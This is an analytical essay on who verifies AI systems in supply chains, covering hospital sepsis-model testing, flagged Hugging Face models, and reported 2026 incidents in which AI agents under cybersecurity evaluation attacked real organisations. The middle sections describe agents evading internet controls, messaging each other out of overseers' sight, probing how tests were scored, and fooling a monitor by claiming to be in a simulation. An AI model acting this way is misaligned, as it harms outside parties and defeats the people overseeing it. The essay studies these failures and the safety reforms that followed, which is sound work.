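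Epic could have tested the model at more sites with a better definition. Any hospital that stored the model's scores could have compared them with its own patients' records, as the researchers did in 2021. Neither needed the other's confidential information, because the test requires only the scores and the outcomes. Hospitals probably accepted Epic's validation as sufficient, much as the bank accepted the software firm's test report.

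In 2022, Epic released a revised model that addressed several of the criticisms and that hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures, and it performed better than the old model at every site.

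Even so, a hospital couldn't safely copy another's alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory, in Georgia, could use 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. False alarms were also common, and staff had to handle 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital test the model locally.

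The old model also stayed in use after the 2021 findings. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organizations still used it, while 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version.

### Which hospitals test their tools

More hospitals now run local tests. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey for the US government. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data. The share that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that had tested all or most for bias rose from 44% to 57%.

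In 2024, 15% of the hospitals using predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, according to a survey that relied on hospitals' own reports. About half of the hospitals responded, and the survey didn't record how good the tests were.

Testing rates differed widely between hospitals. Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those that belong to a group. Part of this gap may come from how groups count, because the question covered data from "your hospital or health system", so one test at a group's main hospital could count for every member. Epic's alarm settings varied so much between sites that a test at the main hospital may be a poor guide to a model's accuracy at a small branch. Rural hospitals were also less likely than urban ones to have tested their models, at 60% against 75%.

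Most hospitals have made someone accountable for evaluating models, at least on paper, but many lack the means to do it. Only 3% of hospitals in the survey chose "none of the above" when asked who was accountable, so a missing duty doesn't explain the gap very well. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (2025) describes health care organizations without the expert staff, money or computer systems to manage AI tools after buying them. In *AI use is growing in healthcare*, Taylor (2026) reports that an Oklahoma researcher wants investment in rural hospitals because they can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

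When Robert Califf was commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration, he didn't believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American. The four health systems that tested Epic's new sepsis model are a partial counterexample, but they are large organizations with researchers on staff. They also tested only how well the model predicted sepsis and didn't try to establish whether it saved lives.

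Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure an alarm's accuracy precisely, a problem that money alone can't solve. Suppose a rural hospital treats 40 sepsis patients in a year and its alarm catches 24 of them, or 60%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 75%, so the hospital can't tell a mediocre alarm from a fairly good one. MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four systems in the 2026 study, had 1,850 sepsis cases in about a year. At the same 60% rate, its interval would run from about 58% to 62%. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) likewise finds that limited data makes evaluations of predictive models in rural areas less robust. Similar small hospitals could pool their data, but someone would have to organize and pay for it.

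Hospitals' AI tools are changing faster than surveys of testing can track. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. They didn't report how many hospitals test these tools. The 2024 survey results on testing cover predictive models, and a hospital that knows how to check a risk score against outcomes may not know how to check thousands of written notes.

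Rural hospitals will probably get more AI before they get much better at testing it. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, expect a $50 billion federal program to bring many new AI tools to rural areas, though there is little evidence that such tools improve care there. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification that covers monitoring and validation. It is voluntary (HIT Consultant), and the hospitals least able to test their tools are the least likely to apply.

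### Warnings that stay with the model file

More than 100 organizations kept Epic's old sepsis model for years after researchers had published its faults. Something similar happens with AI models that anyone can download. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Some had hidden backdoors, and others used pickle, a file format that can run an attacker's code on a user's computer as soon as a program loads the file.

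Nguyen and colleagues searched for the names of these models in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They found 3,757 of the names in 5,040 projects. The model mentioned most often was a dummy that programmers use to test other software, so the totals overstate the danger somewhat.

A more worrying example is a sentiment classifier that users had downloaded more than 655,000 times. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 public applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those 24 had switched to a safer file format. Most of the 24 had also not been scanned for security problems, so a developer who chose one might see no warning.

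The researchers analyzed how 1,156 program files handled the flagged models. In the recurring code patterns, they found no step that verified where a model came from or made it safe to load. Some developers had turned on an option that lets a downloaded model run its own code. The study can't show whether these developers had seen the warnings, and a program's mention of a model doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. But the warnings are on the original model's page, while developers reuse the model in other models, software packages and applications.

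A programmer who downloads a flagged model directly can look up its name in the public database in a minute. But nobody has made this check the programmer's job, and the software works without it. A company that buys a finished application is worse off, because it may not know that the application contains the model.

### Duty, access or incentive

The cases can be sorted by what seems to have been the main obstacle, although most of them involve more than one.

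| Check | Who could have run it | What was mainly missing | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a business's own agent does without approval | The business, with the platform's help | Duty | One named party, or divided duties |
| Whether the original sepsis alarm worked at a large hospital | The hospital or Epic | Duty | One named party |
| Whether a downloaded model has a security warning | The programmer | Duty | Divided duties, with automatic tests |
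| Which part of a hiring system causes a disparity | No single party | Access | Auditors with a right of access |
| Whether a whole hiring process favors one group | The employer | Incentive | Liability, if someone also has to count |
| Whether a tool works at a small hospital | The hospital, jointly with others | Incentive, because the test costs too much for one hospital | Outside testers who work for many hospitals |

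When a duty is missing, it helps to assign it to a party that already has most of what it needs. The business that sets up an agent knows what the agent is supposed to do and can check its own records afterward. HubSpot would still have to provide a safe copy of the platform for testing and announce changes, so the two views that assign duties work best together. For flagged models, the duty could be largely automated. Nguyen and colleagues recommend safer default settings in the software that loads models. Software that blocked flagged models would protect even programmers who never read security warnings.

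External technical tests are good at detecting a substituted model, because a customer can see everything the test needs. They are less useful for tracing a disparity through several vendors' hiring tools, where somebody has to run the components separately and in combination. An auditor could do that with a right to examine each vendor's system, which Local Law 144 doesn't provide. Missing access may also be more common than the table suggests, since researchers mostly study systems they can access. Researchers could measure the sepsis model because hospitals had kept its scores. A fault that no outsider could observe would probably never have been studied.

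Missing incentives are the hardest problem to fix, and adding liability can backfire. Employers are already liable for discrimination, which is one reason they avoid producing figures that could reveal it. More liability would help only if employers couldn't protect themselves by not collecting those figures, for instance if courts presumed discrimination when an employer had kept none. The EU's product liability directive has a similar rule for defendants who fail to disclose evidence, but it doesn't cover discrimination.

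The threat of a lawsuit wouldn't give a small hospital the money for a statistician or more sepsis patients to test the alarm on. The hospital might switch the alarm off without knowing whether that would help or harm patients. A shared testing service could find out, because many hospitals would split its cost and it would have enough patients to get a clear answer.

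## When the test environment has several owners: the 2026 incidents

A testing service shared by many customers can also make one mistake that affects them all. In 2026, this happened at Irregular, a security company that tests AI labs' new models before release. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real organizations' systems during its tests because the test environments had an unintended internet connection. The organizations that failed to check were themselves verifiers, so the problem of many hands can affect the testing of an AI system as well as the system itself.

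### The open connection

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. Labs usually run them without the safeguards that come with a released model, to find out what the model can do. This is safe only if the model can't do harm outside the exercise.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt told its Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Irregular's environment did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the language of contracts, the prompt relied on an assumption that no other part of the system guaranteed.

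There were several chances to discover this. Irregular normally checks that a scenario's fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one, but in one case it missed a match with a real web address. Before each test, either company could have tried to reach the internet from inside the environment. During the test, someone could have watched the model's activity live. Afterwards, as Anthropic concedes, both companies "could have reviewed evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly." The victims might also have noticed, but the two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not.

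Anthropic did not begin reviewing its test runs until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it examined. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for three months. Anthropic already had the transcripts, so it mainly lacked a duty to check them, not access.

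Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the environments' network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them." In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company's first reply had not addressed this question. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked which standards governed isolation and monitoring in Irregular's tests, and whether anyone followed them.

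### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August after disclosures by the company's customers, agrees that the internet access was unintentional and focuses on the scenario with the matching name. The model's instructions included the addresses of the fictional company's machines inside the test network, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed on that network. In a few runs, models targeted the real web address without being told to.

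Irregular explains that labs usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that one round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations, often with different settings. Some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's count of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, is consistent with this. Ordinary security monitoring is little help, because a model also sets off alarms when it does what a hacking test requires.

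In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that Irregular gave no dates, named no owners for its fixes and offered no criteria outsiders could use to check them. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec responds to the point about monitoring by saying that telling such activity apart is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing."

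Irregular's difficulty with the logs seems real, but it doesn't explain why nobody tested the connection beforehand. That test has a yes-or-no answer and doesn't require anyone to interpret a model's behavior. Irregular and Anthropic also didn't explain in their first accounts what each believed the other had agreed to, so it's hard to tell whether a clearer contract would have been enough.

### Taking responsibility without settling blame

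Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone." It took forward-looking responsibility without waiting to settle the backward-looking question of who was to blame. If both companies had first negotiated their shares of the blame, each would have had a reason to fix only the problems assigned to it, and some problems might have been assigned to neither.

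Anthropic was also a sensible choice for the role because it wrote the prompt, supplied the models and could withhold them from any tester that didn't meet its conditions. But it doesn't run Irregular's network, so it can take full responsibility only if its partners let it set and check those conditions.

Thompson would probably have reservations about what Anthropic calls a "blameless postmortem", the practice of investigating a failure without looking for culprits so that staff will speak freely. He objected when the September 11 commission did much the same. Casar's question about the logs could be answered without punishing anyone. If nobody had the job of reading them, that job should be created. If somebody did, Anthropic or Irregular needs to find out why that person didn't read them.

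### How the connection hid a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's most recent model had stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

By September the diagnosis had changed. Anthropic's first review had missed a set of transcripts, which its staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. They recorded a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found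 the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Anthropic now blamed the models' conduct as well as the connection. It described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it continues a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The open connection had hidden these faults because it was present in every incident and seemed to explain them all. Without it, no model could have reached a real company. The false statement in the prompt also gave each attack an innocent explanation. But the connection alone can't have been sufficient, since models in the scenario with the matching name usually stayed inside the exercise. By Braham and van Hees's test, the connection and the models' conduct were both causes. Comparing the incidents would mostly reveal what they shared.

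To separate the two causes, Anthropic's researchers restarted models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they received. The results differed by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
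- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.
- The internal research model, whose decision to stop had been the good news in July, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic admits that it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One of its newer automated monitors had the same weakness. When researchers tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the harm as not real. The large scan used Claude as a reviewer, so its results also call for some caution, although it did find the Mythos 5 incident.

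If the connection had been the only problem, Anthropic and Irregular could have fixed it by sealing the environment. But Anthropic is responsible for fixing a fault in the model, and that fault is present wherever the model is used, including by testers who have never worked with Irregular.

### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents internet access in a July 2026 test so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

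Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 35 runs. Nobody had mistakenly left a connection open, so these results support Anthropic's later diagnosis. However, the 17 actions aren't independent pieces of evidence, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve them without going outside the permitted scope. Still, agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

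AISI ran the environment and had chosen its settings, so it was clearly responsible for both, but it had no monitoring designed to watch this kind of test as it ran. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

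### Many teams at OpenAI

The case that started all these reviews was the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, over which California is now suing OpenAI. The company also owned both the models and the environment in that case. It had blocked the agents' internet access, but they found ways around the controls. They also used an internal software service to leave each other messages, although most were supposed to be working separately.

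Different people saw the warning signs at different times. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused the internal service to fail. A security team repaired and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

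The agents then rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run them on these evaluations. It calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

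| | Irregular's tests of Claude | OpenAI's own tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the environment | Irregular, while Anthropic wrote the prompt | OpenAI | AISI |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Allowed on purpose |
| What led to discovery | Another lab's disclosure | A security alert, after earlier signs had not led anyone to stop the tests | A security alert |
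| Time until discovery | About three months for the April incident, about seven for the January one | About eight weeks from the first unauthorized internet access | Three days |

The comparison gives some support to making one named party responsible for the entire test environment, since AISI noticed and stopped its incident fastest. But three cases can't establish this, and AISI's agents may have done something that ordinary monitoring was more likely to catch. OpenAI as a whole had enough information to stop the evaluation in June, but no single team seems to have combined it.

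### METR's review of the OpenAI case

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was under contract to METR. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

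OpenAI defined the review's scope, which excluded its own investigation process and its planned remedies. The review is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in July, but it can't establish who at OpenAI should have acted on the signs in May and June, which is the question that matters most for the problem of many hands.

The terms also show the conflict between independence and knowledge. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cases they point out. Wijk and colleagues also write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. In return, they got access that few outsiders have had.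 When they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

### New rules for testers

Anthropic had strengthened its internal security before the incidents, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." The company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new practices. It has asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the following:

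- Keep the environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task without leaving the permitted scope.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model live, alert a person when it leaves the permitted scope, and end the exercise.

Anthropic wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access." This small change in wording may help because a claim about internet access becomes false if another company misconfigures the network, but an instruction still applies. An instruction also makes the model's conduct easier to judge, since a model that goes online has clearly disobeyed.

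OpenAI's reforms mostly concern who must act. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stopping conditions for tests run by other organizations.

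AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding live monitoring. Irregular disabled the affected test and is expanding its manual review of what models do. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run and to work with customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions. The documentation process addresses the original misunderstanding most directly, and it resembles the interface agreements that carmakers sign with their suppliers.

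### What would show that the gap is closed

METR's review of the Anthropic cases might show whether such reforms are enough, but it had not appeared by early December 2026. In September, Anthropic announced an initial eight-week agreement with METR, which the two sides can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff. According to The Decoder's summary of METR's account, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident can take weeks or months, so the delay isn't necessarily a bad sign.

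A commitment to verify isolation should be backed by evidence that someone does it, such as a dated record for each evaluation that names the person who tried to connect to the internet from inside the environment and gives the result. The companies could also run drills in which someone secretly opens a connection to a harmless address that one of them owns and measures how long the people responsible for monitoring take to notice. The drills would test the arrangement between the companies as well as the software, because an alert that reaches Irregular is of little use if only Anthropic's staff are willing to stop the run.

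A period without incidents would also help, but only if it were very long. If incidents continued at the old rate of about one in 23,500 runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 70,500 runs. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but four of the original six used the same scenario, so the number of runs required should be higher. The runs also count only if somebody has examined them, since Anthropic would have reported a clean record until July 23.

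The law does little to encourage anyone to look for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report serious incidents begin only when a company knows about one. If a company published how many runs it had examined and what it found, outsiders could at least tell a safe environment from an unexamined one.

The fault in the models needs separate evidence, because a perfectly sealed environment would stop it from causing harm there but wouldn't remove it. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real systems, since the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Testers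 therefore still need an environment that can contain a misbehaving model, and someone whose job is to check that it can.

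## Whether more checkers produce more checking

Anthropic and Irregular could both have read the logs of the evaluations that went wrong, but for months neither noticed the intrusions. Under several of the five views, the supply chain would nevertheless have more checkers, such as outside auditors, customers who test endpoints and a regulator that inspects the auditors.

In theory, more checkers should catch more faults because a fault has to get past all of them. If four checkers each miss 20% of faults, independently of one another, the chance that a fault gets past all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Out of 10,000 faults, one checker would miss 2,000 and the four together would miss 16.

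This assumes that a fault that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other to get past the rest, and that each checker works as hard as it would alone. Both assumptions can fail, and the second can fail so badly that nobody checks.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something that benefits a whole group. Suppose n companies each gain b if at least one of them runs a test. Each company that runs the test pays its full cost c, which is less than b. Each company decides without knowing what the others will do.

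A company on its own would always run the test. In a group, it does better to run the test if nobody else will and to skip it if somebody else will. If the companies are identical and can't agree on who should go, the equilibrium that treats them all alike is one in which each skips the test with the same probability, q. The value of q follows in three steps:

1. A company that runs the test gets b − c for certain.
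2. A company that skips it gets b unless all n − 1 others skip it too, so it gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.
3. These amounts must be equal, because otherwise every company would choose the better option. So b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody runs the test is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below assume that the test costs a tenth of what it is worth to each company.

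| Companies | Chance that each one tests | Average number of tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody tests rises toward c/b, which is 10% here. The average number of tests also rises, so a regulator that only counted tests would think things were improving. Sharing the task doesn't benefit the companies either, because each gets b − c on average, the same as if it ran the test every time.

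The game also has n lopsided equilibria, in which one company runs the test and the others don't. Diekmann (1993) notes that a group usually can't reach one of these without coordination. Naming a company in advance provides that coordination. The named company knows the others will skip the test, so it runs the test itself, and the chance of no test falls to zero. It needs no threat of a penalty, as long as the test is worth more to it than it costs. Being named would not be enough for a small hospital that can't afford to evaluate its own alarm.

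The model assumes that the companies can't communicate, that nobody has assigned the job, that all have the same costs and benefits, and that a test always works. Relaxing these assumptions doesn't necessarily help. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that if the parties can watch one another, each has a reason to wait, hoping another will go first, and the delay does harm. Avoiding duplicate work doesn't solve the problem either, since *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) proves that larger groups still fail more often even when only one of the volunteers has to act.

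However, larger groups can do better if the burden on each volunteer falls steeply as others join in. Experiments have not generally confirmed the prediction that larger groups fail more often, and *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups overcome free riding. The model is more reliable for explaining how a check that everyone wants can fail to happen than for predicting how often it will.

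### One good check or a chain of them

In the volunteer's dilemma, a company either runs the test or doesn't. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) instead lets each party choose how much effort to make, and the result depends on how those efforts combine. If a city's safety depends on how much work its builders put into one wall, the total effort matters. If there are several walls and only the highest counts, the best effort matters. If attackers will climb one wall at its lowest point, the weakest effort matters.

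Suppose that effort x makes a system work with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. One company values a working system at ten times the cost of a unit of effort, and another values it at five times. If each company worked alone and stopped when more effort would cost more than it gained, the first would make the system 90% reliable and the second 80%.

| What reliability depends on | Reliability the companies choose | Who does the work | Best level for the two together |
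|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort, or the best effort | 90% | Only the company that cares more | 93% |
| The weakest effort | 80% | Both, at the level of the company that cares less | 87% |

When reliability depends on total effort (the top row), a third company adds nothing unless it has more to gain per unit of effort than the two already there. When reliability depends on the weakest effort (the bottom row), a third company with even less to gain leads the others to reduce their effort to its level. Varian finds that when parties differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

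Verifying an AI product involves some work that one party can do for everyone and some that every party must do. One thorough test of the bank's running agent would be enough, whoever ran it, so extra testers may rely on the best one. Notice of changes depends on the least diligent supplier, because a single host that changes its software without telling anyone can invalidate everyone's results. This suggests naming one party to test the whole system while requiring every supplier to give notice of changes.

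The order in which the parties act matters too. If the company that cares more goes first, it can do nothing and leave the other to make the system 80% reliable, which in the example it prefers to making it 90% reliable itself. Varian proves that when reliability depends on total effort, acting in sequence never makes the system more reliable than acting simultaneously, and can make it less so. The best sequence for reliability is the one where the party with less to gain per unit of effort goes first. In AI supply chains the order is fixed and the developer goes first, so a developer with a lot to lose may still cut back on testing if it expects its customers to test.

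Varian's results also complicate Nissenbaum's case for strict liability. When one party's effort can replace another's, strict liability can produce the right amount of effort if the party that can prevent harm most cheaply pays for everyone's losses. When the outcome depends on whoever makes the least effort, strict liability generally fails, and courts need a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care. A supply chain that needs both one good test and notice from everybody may therefore need both rules.

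### More guards, less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan went further and argued that extra protection can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He gave three reasons for caution, which Ghaffarzadegan explains and simulates in *How a System Backfires*.

Sagan's first reason that adding guards can fail to improve security is the common-mode error, a single fault that disables everything at once. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, a new guard could be working for the attackers. Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. His third is overcompensation, in which an organization that feels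 safer takes bigger risks.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone. Each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every addition, instead of subtracting. The formulas give these chances that at least one guard stops an attack:

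| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm, and a sixth makes the site defenseless. With Bunn's multiplier of 0.95, the force soon becomes almost 100% effective and stays that way well beyond 15 guards. With 0.85, its effectiveness peaks at about 92% and then declines gradually, to about 70% with 15 guards, which is slightly worse than a single guard. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many sites around the world employ large forces, but stresses that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. Guards may even become more effective in larger numbers, because people who expect to lose a fight are more likely to run away.

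Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports part of Sagan's argument. Common-mode errors made security fall as the force grew, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, though it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. But the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it can only show that they are consistent and doesn't settle the dispute with Bunn.

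For AI, shared blind spots look like a more serious problem than disloyal guards. Suppose the four checkers from the opening calculation all use the same set of test conversations, and 5% of faults never appear in those conversations. If each checker still catches 80% of all faults, together they miss about 5.1%, roughly 30 times the original 0.16%. Adding a hundred more checkers with the same test set couldn't bring the figure below 5%.

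Checkers' errors are likely to overlap when companies use AI models to check other models, since most AI agents run on one of three model families. Even separately trained neural networks can make errors on the same cases, so a second model used as a reviewer may miss the first model's errors.

Bunn also warns that a site hiring many guards in a hurry may lower its standards, shorten their training and hold down their pay. Laws that require AI audits could have a similar effect, because few people specialize in evaluating the most advanced models.

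### What happens when people share a check

Psychologists have measured shirking directly and call it social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated chemical plant control room. The participants had to do three tasks at once, one of which was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, 144 times in about 48 minutes. The researchers told half of the participants that they alone were responsible for this check, and the other half that a partner was doing the same check and that only the pair's joint result would count.

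People who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs covered 125, which wasn't significantly more than one person managed alone. Two people who each kept up the solo rate and worked independently would have covered about 137. With so few participants, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the second person, but it shows that loafing can cancel much of what a second checker should add.

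The automated system in that experiment never failed, but in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which used a similar task, it sometimes did. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and even the combined results of a pair were no better than one person's. Another group, who were told to expect feedback on their individual performance, monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found in a study of 46 people that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

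Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), Cymek asked people to search blurred images for a rare letter E, much as radiologists search X-rays for tumors. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, and neither inspector reduced their effort. Solo workers found 40% of the letters and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for solo workers.

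In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The researcher had scripted them to be perfect for three quarters of the session and absent for the rest. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, though the difference between 7.0 and 7.6 wasn't statistically significant. In the last quarter, without the marks, pairs still found 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for individuals.

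Cymek suggests that competing tasks may explain why loafing was so much stronger in the control room. An earlier control-room study found that second inspectors cut their effort sharply when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, but not when they couldn't. In a document-checking study, too, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first had been very reliable, but not if the first had been mediocre. Results from hospitals are mixed. Some studies found that a second radiologist catches a few more cancers, one found no difference, and another found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain.

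The conditions that encouraged loafing are common in AI supply chains. A bank's staff have many other duties, and they usually see a reputable supplier's clean test report before deciding whether to run their own test. The comparison is limited because these experiments lasted about an hour and involved strangers with little at stake, while companies have contracts and money to lose. But even in the favorable experiments, every participant had an explicit instruction to inspect the images, while none of the companies in the bank example had one to test the refund rule.

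### Safety rules at the start or end of the chain

A government could give such an instruction by law, but which party it instructs affects what the others do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this using a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. Next, the developer brings the technology to safety level d, and the specialist raises it to a final level s.

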